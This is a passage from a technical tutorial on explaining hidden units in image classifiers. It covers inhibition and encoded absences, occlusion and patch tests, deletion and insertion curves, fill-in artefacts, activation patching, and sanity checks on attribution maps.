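| ReLU(−3 × stripes) | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(2 × fur − 3 × stripes), with fur present | 2 | 0 |
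| ReLU(2 − 3 × stripes) | 2 | 0 |

The positive input comes from another concept in the second row and from the bias in the third. Hesse and colleagues add that it can come from an average over the previous layer. If it comes from the bias, the unit fires on an image without stripes even though its map is blank.

Units followed by a function such as tanh, which passes on negative values, don't need this positive input. Their negative values could indicate that a concept is present and their positive values that it is absent, and we would then have to reverse how we interpret the images with the highest and lowest activations.

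### Attribution on images of other classes

Hesse and colleagues' first remedy is to keep the target and change the images. To explain a class logit, they compute its attribution on photographs of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. A hidden unit has no class of its own, so the procedure becomes:

1. Use the unit's pre-activation as the target, so that the map isn't blank when the unit is silent.
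2. Choose a varied set of images, including many on which the unit is weak or silent.
3. Compute the unit map for each image and mark the regions with large negative values.
4. Look for a concept that these regions share.
5. Add the concept to images that activate the unit, and check whether the activation falls.

They tried the approach on a network they built by hand, so they knew which absence it encoded. The network imitates the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of motion detection in flies, and takes two consecutive video frames as input. Its first layer detects left-to-right motion, $L$, and right-to-left motion, $R$. One output computes $L - R$ and the other $0.5L + 0.5R$, each averaged over all positions.

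On a video with only left-to-right motion, integrated gradients for the $L - R$ output highlighted that motion but showed nothing about $R$. On a video with motion in both directions, they assigned negative attributions to the right-to-left motion. The patch that activated this output least also showed right-to-left motion. The lowest value of the $0.5L + 0.5R$ output was zero, so nothing in these videos inhibited it.

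Hesse and colleagues then trained a small network to classify images by whether they contained a green pixel. They generated 20,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 pixels in mixtures of red and blue, and added one green pixel to half of them. The network had two layers with two channels each and no biases. As in the mechanism described above, its "no green" output learned a positive weight from the channel for red and blue and a negative weight from the channel for green. Without biases, only the red and blue pixels could give this output positive input when an image had no green.

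On images without green, the attribution for the "no green" output highlighted only the red and blue pixels, although their number had no connection to the class. On images with a green pixel, that pixel had a negative attribution. Less expectedly, the red and blue pixels had negative attributions to the "green" output, so the network had also encoded an absence that carried no information about the class. An encoded absence can therefore be real without being useful. (The network didn't always train reliably, and these results come from the best of five runs.)

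The main drawback is the number of attribution maps required. With two classes, adding non-target attribution roughly doubled the computation in a later training experiment, and explaining all 1,000 ImageNet logits would take 1,000 maps per photograph. To reduce the computation for ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found the ten patches that activated each channel least and computed attributions only on the photographs that contained them. The average negative attribution was 178.25, compared with 112.44 for ten random photographs. The selected photographs therefore showed more inhibition than random ones, but the high value for random photographs suggests a lot of noise, or inhibitors that are common to most photographs.

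Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative attribution does not prove that a unit encodes an absence. Attributions are noisy, and treating a negative region as an inhibitor assumes that whatever replaced it would have no effect on the unit. If grass and sand both lower a unit by 3, replacing the grass with sand leaves the unit unchanged. Superposition can also produce negative attributions for irrelevant objects, like the wheel in the earlier example.

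The choice of target can cause the same mistake. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proves that a feature weakly supporting a class can have a negative attribution if the target is a softmax probability. This is one more reason to explain logits. Suppose the logits for "dog" and "cat" are both 0, and a collar adds 1 to "dog" and 3 to "cat". The collar raises the logit for "dog" but lowers its probability from 0.5 to about 0.12.

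### Inputs that minimise the pre-activation

The second remedy is to search directly for the input that lowers the unit most:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x z_j(x)$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's pre-activation. There are two ways to carry out the search:

1. Run many real images or patches through the network, rank them by the unit's pre-activation, and inspect several from the bottom of the ranking.
2. Start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that lowers the pre-activation.

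The second way reverses an old technique by generating an input that minimises a unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) generated images that maximise activation and mentioned that optimisation could also produce a "very negative example", but presented this as a way to get more variety. Hesse and colleagues' contribution is to interpret such an input as showing what must be absent for the unit to activate.

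Optimising an image without constraints mostly produces high-frequency noise that doesn't occur in photographs, according to *Feature Visualization*. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting the image slightly at each step, reduces the noise. A learned model of natural images gives more realistic results, but then it may be unclear which parts of the image came from the unit and which from the model.

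Searching real images avoids the noise but requires many forward passes. A 48-pixel window moved 16 pixels at a time gives 144 patches in a 224-pixel photograph, although each pass gives results for every channel in the layer. Real patches also contain several things at once, so the lowest-scoring patch may show a snout, some fur and a fence when only one of them inhibits the unit.

Contrast can also distort the ranking. If a unit responds linearly, doubling a patch's contrast could change its value from −10 to −20 without changing the pattern. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) addresses this in a study of neurons in monkey visual cortex. It scales 1.2 million ImageNet images to the same overall strength within each neuron's receptive field, then runs them through a model of the neurons to find the images that activate each one most and least. The same scaling would be sensible for an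 image classifier.

### Pasting inhibiting patches into photographs

A very low pre-activation doesn't show whether the inhibitor matters when the unit would otherwise fire. Hesse and colleagues tested this on three ImageNet classifiers: VGG19, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, which is a vision transformer. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 validation photographs with the highest activation and pasted a 48 × 48 patch into a random corner of each. The patch was random, one of the most activating for that channel, or one of the eight least activating. The average values were:

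| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, random patches lowered the average by 0.30 and the least activating patches by 2.04, so covering a corner and adding sharp edges explains only a small part of the drop. The least activating patches also lowered the average more than random ones did with patches of 32 and 64 pixels, and with 50 or 200 photographs per channel. The same was true in earlier blocks of ResNet-50, though the effect was weak in the middle of the network. In the third block, for example, the average was 0.24 with random patches and 0.18 with the least activating ones.

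The figures for the two convolutional networks are averages over all positions, while those for ViT-B/16 are based on the lowest value at any position, so the sizes of the two sets of figures aren't comparable. The lowest value is also more sensitive to a local change, because one strongly inhibited position is enough to lower it.

The averages for the convolutional networks have a different problem. With 64-pixel patches, the VGG19 average fell to −0.38, so it must include negative pre-ReLU values. Suppose a channel has a value of 98 at a dog's head and 0 at the other 48 positions, for an average of 2. A patch that lowers one corner position to −49 halves the average, but the value at the dog's head is still 98, and the average after the ReLU is still 2. The drop shows that the patches inhibit the channel somewhere, but it may overstate how much they weaken its response to the original object.

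Hesse and colleagues also counted the channels whose values differed significantly between random and least activating patches. They found 512 of 512 in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. These counts show that inhibition is widespread, but because the definition accepts any drop, however small, they don't show that each channel responds to the absence of something recognisable.

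To test whether the effect changes predictions, Hesse and colleagues took every validation photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found its most important channel in the penultimate layer, and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the photograph's border. The prediction changed in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. However, the patches show animals and objects that can support other classes. When the researchers prevented any unit's activation from rising above its original value, the rates fell to 8.2 per cent for the least activating patches and 3.5 per cent for random ones. Most of the 84 per cent therefore depended on new positive evidence. The remaining difference is a fairer estimate of the effect of inhibition, though a conservative one, because the patches targeted only one channel per photograph.

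The channels the researchers inspected suggest that encoding absences may help the network tell similar classes apart. One channel that was important for "Border collie" responded to features of that breed, and its least activating patches showed features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog. The researchers chose three of each channel's eight least activating patches by hand to make the pictures clearer, and the full sets for two of the channels showed several different concepts. The pattern is plausible, but they did not measure how common it is.

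Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that pasting a patch only approximates the intervention in the definition, because the patch also removes whatever was underneath. They checked the approximation on two networks for which they could add the concept exactly as they had generated it in the training data. In the green-pixel network, both methods lowered the average output from 0.22 to −0.11. In a skin-lesion classifier, adding the concept exactly lowered the output from −0.06 to −0.73, while pasting a patch lowered it to −0.98. Pasting changed the output in the right direction both times but exaggerated the second drop by more than a third.

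### The difference from a logical NOT

Other explanations also involve absence, in different senses. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) looks for "pertinent negatives", factors whose absence is necessary for a classification, as the absence of chills might be for a diagnosis. Hesse and colleagues object that its image experiments used only black-and-white digits and equated absence with black pixels. In a photograph, a black region may itself be an object.

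Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe channels with logical formulas. They mark the positions where a channel's activation is in its top 0.5 per cent, then search for the combination of labelled concepts whose area best matches the marked area, measured as the overlap of the two areas divided by their union. For one channel of a scene classifier, the search returned "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Of 128 channels they inspected, 88 had a meaningful formula, and 10 of those had the form "this AND NOT that".

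The NOT in such a formula describes where the channel fires and doesn't require inhibition. Suppose water covers 100 pixels, 40 of them blue, and a channel fires on the other 60. The formula "water" scores 60/100, and "water AND NOT blue" scores 60/60. The channel might have a negative weight from a blue detector, or it might detect brown water and ignore blue. Both would give the same marked area and formula. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends the method to lower ranges of activation, but a match with a labelled area still can't distinguish these two causes.

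When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts that followed a NOT, the average in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches in the same channels. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15. This supports the distinction, but pasting in patches is a somewhat unfair test of the formulas, because "water AND NOT blue" concerns the colour of the water itself, which a blue patch in a corner does not change.

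When Mu and Andreas made the water blue, many models changed their prediction from "swimming hole" to "grotto". This shows that the colour matters to the prediction, but recolouring removes the brown as well as adding the blue, so the result doesn't show that blue inhibits the channel. Mu and Andreas also warn against treating their explanations as causal proof.

### A shortcut based on absence

A bias can remain after a correction seems to have worked if we overlook that the network encodes an absence. In the ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs, colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions, and a classifier can learn to use them. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this bias by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. A network can then learn that a patch is evidence for "benign" and also that it is evidence against "malignant".

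A common correction adds a penalty to the training loss whenever pixels inside the patch have large attributions to the correct class. Because only benign images had patches, this penalised the patch's effect on the benign output and ignored its effect on the malignant one. Hesse and colleagues added a second penalty for the patch's attribution to the malignant output on the same benign images. They trained each version five times and measured its average accuracy over the two classes:

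| Training | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Penalty for the benign output | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Penalty for both outputs | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The single penalty seems to have mostly worked on images without patches. But when the researchers put patches on the malignant images instead, the network with that penalty recognised only 17 per cent of those images. On benign images, the patch had a negative attribution to the malignant output, as would be expected if the network had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy.

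With both penalties, accuracy on images without patches matched the 0.81 of a network trained on unbiased images, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that they removed the bias. That conclusion seems too strong, because the network still recognised only 43 per cent of malignant lesions with a patch. The method also needs an outline of each patch. In addition, the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by testing on unbiased images, which someone correcting a real dataset may not have.

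The second penalty also helped when only half of the training samples contained the bias. With patches on the malignant images, accuracy was 0.41 without a penalty, 0.46 with the original penalty alone and 0.64 with both. For a vision transformer trained on the full bias, the figures were 0.16, 0.56 and 0.60, so the original penalty accounted for most of its improvement.

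## Testing an explanation by changing the image

A unit map can add up to the right total and still point to the wrong regions. The direct way to check it is to change a region of the photograph, run the network again, and compare the change in the unit's activation with the change the map predicts.

### Predicting the change

We should write the prediction down as a number before running the edited photograph, because it is easy to explain almost any result afterwards. For a map made with gradient times input, the predicted fall in the unit's pre-activation $h$ when we edit a region $S$ is

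$$\Delta_S = \sum_{i \in S} (x_i - f_i)\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the original value of pixel $i$ and $f_i$ is its replacement. If every replacement is zero, this is the sum of the region's attributions. Other replacements give other predictions. For a pixel with a value of 0.8 and a gradient of 2, the predicted fall is 1.6 if we set the pixel to zero but only 0.6 if we set it to a grey of 0.5. When we blur a region, $f_i$ is the blurred value of the pixel. For a map made with integrated gradients, the simplest choice is to fill the region from the baseline image.

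It helps to choose the regions without looking at the attribution map, for example by dividing the image into squares or outlining its objects. The top 5 per cent of pixels in a noisy map are often scattered across the image, and replacing them would damage every texture in it.

Suppose we replace five regions of a dog photograph, one at a time, and get these invented results:

| Region | Predicted fall in the unit | Measured fall in the unit | Measured fall in the "dog" logit |
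|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Eye | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Fur | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Sky | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Grass | −1.5 | −0.9 | 0.7 |

We use the unit's values before the ReLU, because the ReLU would clip any fall larger than the activation. Recording the channel's highest activation anywhere in the photograph is also useful. If that stays the same after we cover the ear, the channel may be responding just as strongly to the dog's other ear.

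### Control regions

Covering any part of a photograph removes pixels and adds edges, so a drop of 1.8 in the unit's activation is hard to interpret without knowing what covering other regions does. The basic control is to cover random regions of the same size and shape, filled in the same way. If covering the ear lowers the activation more than covering 195 of 200 such regions does, the drop is probably not just a result of covering part of the image.

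The random regions have to lie inside the unit's receptive field, since a region outside it can't affect the unit. They should also lie about as far from the field's centre as the ear does, because influence falls off towards the edge, as Luo and colleagues found. One convenient way to match both shape and position is to reuse the outlines of top-ranked regions from other photographs in the sample, keeping each outline's position relative to the unit.

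Removing regions with low attributions is a stricter control, because the map predicts a specific effect. *Learn to Rank* (2026) tests class maps by removing either the most-attributed or the least-attributed regions and tracking the classifier's accuracy each time. In a signed unit map, the lowest values are negative, and removing those regions should raise the unit's activation. Removing regions with values near zero, like the sky in the table, should have no effect, so the two groups need separate tests.

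### Measuring the unit and the logit separately

In the table, removing the fur barely changes the unit's activation but lowers the logit more than any other removal. Removing the grass raises the activation and lowers the logit. Someone who measured only the logit would conclude that the map omitted the fur and was wrong about the grass, although its predictions of how the unit would respond to both removals were reasonable.

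Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog for which the most active unit they found in a ResNet-101 layer detected a ball, which they judged unimportant for the class. The second most active unit detected a dog's head. We expect that covering the ball would greatly lower the first unit's activation but leave the sheepdog logit almost unchanged.

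A class score can also recover without the unit. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched for masks that would let VGG-16 and ResNet-50 recognise a photograph from as few pixels as possible. Using the original photograph, they then switched off channels in the last convolutional block one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. With those channels off, the scores of ordinary attribution maps on the same test fell to between 36 and 46 per cent of their earlier values, while the optimised masks kept 79 per cent of their score on VGG-16 and 82 per cent on ResNet-50. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect.

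The network had therefore classified the edited images correctly largely through channels that mattered little in the original photograph. Zhang and McMillan designed their masks to exploit the test, so ordinary edits should have less of this effect. Still, if the logit recovers when we restore an ear, that doesn't show that the unit under study caused the recovery.

### Scoring the predictions

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. For $n$ regions without ties, it is

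$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a region's two ranks. In the table, the predictions and measurements disagree only about the order of the ear and the eye, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Between the same predictions and the logit, it is only 0.3. The lower figure doesn't count against the map, because the map's target was the unit.

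One photograph isn't enough, though. Five of the 120 possible orderings of five regions score 0.9 or higher, so about 4 in 100 worthless maps would do this well by luck. We should repeat the test on held-out photographs, which played no part in choosing the unit, describing it or settling the method. Each photograph gives one correlation. If 50 photographs have an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95 per cent interval for the average is about 0.52 to 0.68. Treating all 250 regions as independent would usually make the interval too narrow, because regions in one photograph share gradients and errors.

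Rank correlation does not measure the size of the changes, so a map whose predictions are all ten times too large can still score 1. A plot of predicted against measured change will show the error in scale.

### Sliding a patch across the image

Covering regions can also produce a map without gradients. Zhou and colleagues did this to measure effective receptive fields. They chose the images that activated each channel most strongly from a set of 200,000. They moved their 11 × 11 patch of random pixels across each image 3 pixels at a time and recorded the changes in activation as a "discrepancy map". Finally, they shifted each map so that the most active unit was at its centre, and averaged the maps.

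In their scene classifier, the measured receptive field after the first pooling layer was 17.8 pixels wide, close to the theoretical 19. It was 52 pixels wide in the third convolutional layer, where the theoretical width was 99, and 60 in the fourth, where it was 131. The reported spread also grew with depth, from under 2 pixels to 20 after the last pooling layer, so a single width for a deep layer can be quite wrong for a particular channel.

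A claim about one photograph should rest on that photograph's own discrepancy map, before averaging, with the sign of each change kept. *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) gives a version of the algorithm that sums the absolute differences over the whole channel. If covering some grass raises the unit by 3, that change adds as much to the sum as covering an ear that lowers the unit by 3. The sum also includes changes at every other position in the channel.

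The result also depends on the patch size. An 11-pixel patch can't hide an ear 40 pixels wide, so the unit may keep firing on the part still visible. Repeating the procedure with two or three patch sizes would reveal this, and larger patches need fewer positions to cover the image.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two widely used tests of a map's whole ranking of pixels. Deletion removes pixels from the photograph, starting with the most important, and tracks the probability of the class. A better map makes the probability drop faster, which gives a smaller area under the curve. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas, so a larger area is better.

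For a hidden unit, we can track the activation instead. Suppose a unit's activation is 8, with 4 coming from an ear, 3 from an eye, 1 from fur and 0 from the sky. The four regions are the same size, and their contributions add up. We divide the area under each curve by the original activation, so the scores run from 0 to 1.

| Test and order | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Area |
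|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: ear, eye, fur, sky | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Insertion: ear, eye, fur, sky | 0 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0.72 |
| Deletion: sky, fur, eye, ear | 8 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Insertion: sky, fur, eye, ear | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0.28 |

Deleting the least important regions first produces the same images, in reverse order, as inserting the most important ones first, if the fill-in for deletion matches the starting canvas for insertion. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses this reversed deletion. It starts with the least relevant pixels and replaces up to 90 per cent of the image with the average colour, and a larger area is better.

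The two areas for each order in the table add up to 1, so here the second test adds nothing to the first. They become more informative when regions interact. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, describe a weakness of each test when it changes one part at a time. If several parts of a photograph contain similar evidence, removing one may have little effect. And a part inserted alone into a blank image loses the context that it had in the photograph. Two small units with inputs $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1 in the photograph, show the difference:

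| Unit | Whole photograph | One part removed | One part inserted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough: $\min(a+b, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both parts are necessary: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first unit's evidence looks irrelevant when only one part is removed, and the second unit's looks irrelevant when only one part is inserted. Using both removal and insertion, and removing the main regions together as well as one at a time, catches both cases.

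One variant needs no attribution map. Zhou and colleagues divided photographs into segments and repeatedly removed the segment whose absence lowered the class score least, stopping when the classification became wrong. When they used outlined objects as the segments, the simplified bedroom images still contained the bed in 87 per cent of cases and the window in 21 per cent. The same procedure would work for a hidden unit, stopping, for example, when its activation has halved. If the remaining segments are not the ones with large attributions, the attribution map needs to be checked again.

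### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that edited photographs don't resemble the images the network learned from. A unit's activation might fall because the edit removed what the unit responds to, or because a grey rectangle disrupts the layers below the unit. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows a case in which masking any small part of a photograph made convolutional networks output the wrong class. The prediction seemed to depend more on the pattern of the mask than on what remained visible.

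Editing an image can also add features that the network responds to. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon, so they insert pixels into a blurred image to avoid sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contained from its surroundings. Added edges can affect hidden units too, and a circular mask would be a particularly bad choice for testing a curve detector.

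Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, found that even fill-ins that look neutral affect the result for convolutional networks. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 fill-ins, including noise, constant colours and local averages. The methods' ranking on the deletion test depended on the fill-in. Picard and colleagues also tested some fill-ins by giving the network an image made entirely of the fill-in, and it still confidently predicted a class for most of them.

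Picard and colleagues also prove that, even for a purely linear model, the best ranking of pixels depends on the fill-in. Suppose the weights are 1 and 3 and the pixels are 6 and 1. Setting each pixel to zero changes the output by 6 and 3, so the first pixel matters more, as gradient times input predicts. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second matters more, as the plain gradient predicts. Picard and colleagues treat this as a contradiction in the test. It seems fairer to say that the two fill-ins measure the effects of different changes, and that anyone claiming one pixel matters more has to specify the change.

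Insertion gave more stable rankings, but for a bad reason, since about 80 per cent of its score came from images far from the training data, measured by distance to the nearest training image in the network's activations. Deletion earned most of its score while the images were still fairly normal. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also prefers deletion, because deletion starts at the photograph while insertion starts far from it. For a hidden unit, the first few deletions are therefore the most trustworthy part of either curve.

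One way to answer the objection is to use several fill-ins and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them. An average colour, a blur and noisy linear imputation, which estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds a little noise, make a reasonable set. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a breast MRI study, the same two methods did best at deletion with every fill-in tested, but their order depended on the fill-in. A similar result for a unit would support the claim that the ear and the eye both matter, without showing which matters more.

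Covering matched random patches is another way to estimate how much of the drop comes from the covering itself. If covering these patches lowers the unit's activation by 0.5 on average and covering the ear lowers it by 1.8, about 1.3 of the drop comes from the ear. This estimate is approximate because covering does only roughly the same damage everywhere in the image.

A generative model can also replace the region with something realistic. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018) compares simple fill-ins, such as the average colour, with models that continue the surrounding texture. Generated fills look more natural, but they may restore the evidence that was removed. In an example from Picard and colleagues, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and the generative model replaces the removed snow with more snow. It might also replace a missing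 ear with another ear, so someone has to inspect the edited images before interpreting an unchanged activation.

Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing fill-ins both removed information well and kept the images normal. Their alternative is an image optimised so that every activation in the network's second-to-last layer is zero. It improved the trade-off, but it may still activate a unit in the middle of the network, so we would need to record the unit's response to it before using it as a fill-in.

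### Patching hidden activations

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the network into another, so it can change the evidence without editing any pixels. Izadi and colleagues use it to explain vision transformers. Their method, CAAP, works as follows:

1. Run the photograph and a blank image through the network, and save the activations from both.
2. Choose one patch of the photograph. Run the blank image again, but replace the activations at that patch and its immediate neighbours with those from the photograph, throughout the first two thirds of the layers.
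3. Let the remaining layers run normally, and record the class score as the patch's attribution.
4. Repeat for every patch.

The copied activations contain information from the surrounding object, which a patch of pixels on a blank image would lack. The method stops before the last third of the layers because each patch's activations there also contain a lot of information about the background.

Izadi and colleagues evaluate the resulting maps by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, both in per cent. On the transformer ViT-L/16, CAAP scored 30.75, compared with 10.86 for maps made by deleting each patch from the photograph. Its lead over maps made by inserting patches of pixels into a blank image is less clear, because the differences printed for that method don't match its insertion and deletion scores. Recalculated from those scores, CAAP's lead ranges from about 2 points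 on one transformer to 17 on another.

Patching doesn't fully resolve the objection about unusual images, because a layer that combines a dog's activations at a few positions with a blank image's activations everywhere else is also unlike anything in training. The scores hardly changed when the blank image was black, white, noisy or the average colour. This suggests that the choice of blank matters little, but it doesn't show that mixing the activations is harmless. The evaluation also deletes and inserts pixels, so it has the same problem that patching was meant to avoid.

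CAAP's advantage nearly disappears on convolutional networks. It scored 49.24 on ResNet-50, against 47.45 for simple deletion, and its deletion area was slightly worse. Its largest gain over simple deletion across the four networks was 2.2 points, on VGG-16. Izadi and colleagues suggest that transformers handle unusual inputs better, and describe CAAP as largely fitted to transformers.

We can also apply the idea of copying activations to a unit in a convolutional network. We choose an earlier layer, copy a region's activations from the photograph's run into the run on a blank input, and measure the unit instead of a class score. In the earlier example of the dog on the lawn, $u$ is 1 on a blank input and rises to 4 when we copy in the ear. Copying the region's blank activations into the photograph's run tests whether the unit needs that region when everything else is present.

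In a convolutional network, each copied activation depends on everything in its receptive field, so the evidence may come from a wider part of the photograph than the copied positions suggest. Copying at an early layer keeps this error small. In a ResNet, shortcut connections carry activations past some layers. We therefore have to copy the values after a shortcut rejoins the main path, or the original signal will bypass the patch.

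### The activation atlas's patch tests

Adding something to a photograph can also test an explanation. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* does this for the features that seemed to separate pairs of similar classes. To test whether the network used its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks, Carter and colleagues took a photograph of a snorkeller, added a picture resembling the round, metallic feature described earlier, and observed how the class scores changed.

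They then tested the detector that baseballs and sharks seemed to share by adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the top class to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". The first change is hard to explain without some shared feature, since a baseball has no other obvious connection with sharks.

A third test added noodles to a photograph of a frying pan to push the classification towards "wok". This lowered the "frying pan" score less than the earlier additions had lowered the scores of the original classes. The atlas had predicted a weaker effect because the noodle feature's attributions to the two classes were closer together. Predicting the size of the effect tests the explanation better than predicting only that the score will change.

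Carter and colleagues also tried each of ten pictures on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The classification changed to the intended class in about 2 in 5 cases. Choosing the most effective size and one of the four corners for each photograph raised the rate to about 1 in 2, though part of that rise comes from having more attempts. They compared each picture with a patch of random noise to check that it wasn't just covering evidence for the original class. A picture of an unrelated object would be a useful further control, because noise has no recognisable shape. They caution that they tested only one network and that some of the features they tried had no effect.

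The flips are good evidence that the atlas can be used to predict which objects will change a class score. They don't show that any particular unit was responsible, because the researchers measured only the scores, and a baseball affects many channels at once. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found that a few channels are important to a scene classifier's performance, so one channel could cause much of the effect. But small changes in hundreds of channels could also produce the same flip.

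To test a single channel, we would first check that the baseball raises the channel's activation more than an unrelated object of the same size does. We would then add the baseball again while holding the channel at its original values. If the baseball shifts the gap between the "great white shark" and "grey whale" logits by 5 points in favour of the shark, but by only 4 points with the channel held fixed, then 1 of the 5 points depends on the channel's response.

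## Testing the attribution method and the reader's understanding

A map can predict the effect of an image edit for the wrong reason. If a dog fills the middle of a photograph, any method that highlights prominent outlines will mark the dog, and covering the dog will lower many units' activations. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, give an example for class scores. They replaced the 9 × 9 pixels around each map's highest point and measured how far the correct class's output fell. On VGG-16, guided backpropagation caused the largest average fall (0.448, against 0.376 for the plain gradient and 0.081 for a random position), even though it depends only weakly on its target, as described earlier.

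We need to know whether the map would look different for another network or unit. If the explanation is meant for people, we also need to know whether they can use it to predict what the unit will do.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replace a trained network's weights with random numbers and compare the saliency maps from before and after. They start with the layer nearest the output and work down, computing a new map after each layer. In another version, they randomise one layer at a time and leave the rest as trained. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned.

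The test used Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially as layers were randomized, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed nearly the same even when every layer was random. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new maps also showed this similarity. With the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

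The outline remains after the network is randomised because these methods multiply the gradients by the pixel values. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 1, 4 and 9. The trained network's gradients are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the randomised network's are −1, −1, 1 and 1. The resulting maps are 0, −1, 4, −9 and 0, −1, 4, 9. Their absolute values are identical to the pixel values, but the rank correlation between the signed maps is −0.2. Comparisons of unit maps made this way should therefore keep the signs.

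For a hidden unit, we have to start the randomisation with the weights into the unit and then move to the layers below it. The layers above can't affect the unit, so randomising them leaves its map unchanged, and someone who started at the logits could wrongly conclude that the method had failed. The pre-activation is the better target here, because a unit with random weights outputs zero after the ReLU about half the time, which would leave its map blank.

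Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they memorised more than 95 per cent of the training images. In these networks, guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a digit. This test is hard to adapt to a hidden unit because channel 76 in one trained network has no counterpart in another.

### Disputes over the randomisation test

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. Its experiments use images of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and networks that learn to name only one of them. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer either method.

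This is a fair objection to testing on photographs with a single prominent object. A trained network may depend on that object, and a random network's map may trace the same outline, so the two maps can agree even if the method is sensitive to the weights. But the objection only partly justifies using guided backpropagation for our purpose, because choosing between two separate objects is much easier than distinguishing two units that respond to different parts of one dog.

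*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave the gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomising the network's weights, but that the results also depended on how the weights were randomised. It suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth, which would add noise to the gradients. If so, a map might change mainly because it became noisier.

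Passing the randomisation test is therefore weak evidence, because a method that scattered dots according to the values of the weights would pass easily. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes too far when it treats low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its maps show what the model sees. Failing the test is more informative, provided the photograph contains several things the unit could have responded to.

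### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, test a change that should leave a map alone. They add a constant $m$ to the input and adjust the biases of the first layer to cancel it:

$$
b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m, \qquad w^\top(x+m) + b_2 = w^\top x + b_1
$$

where $w$ contains the weights into a first-layer unit. Every activation in the network stays the same, and so does every gradient. The only difference is how the network represents colours as numbers.

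Suppose a unit has weights of 2 and 3 and no bias, and the pixels are 1 and 0. Its value is 2. If we subtract 1 from each pixel, the pixels become 0 and −1, and a new bias of 5 keeps the value at 0 − 3 + 5 = 2. But gradient times input changes from 2 and 0 to 0 and −3, much as it changed for the dark-line detector earlier. Each map still adds up to 2 once we include its bias term, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem.

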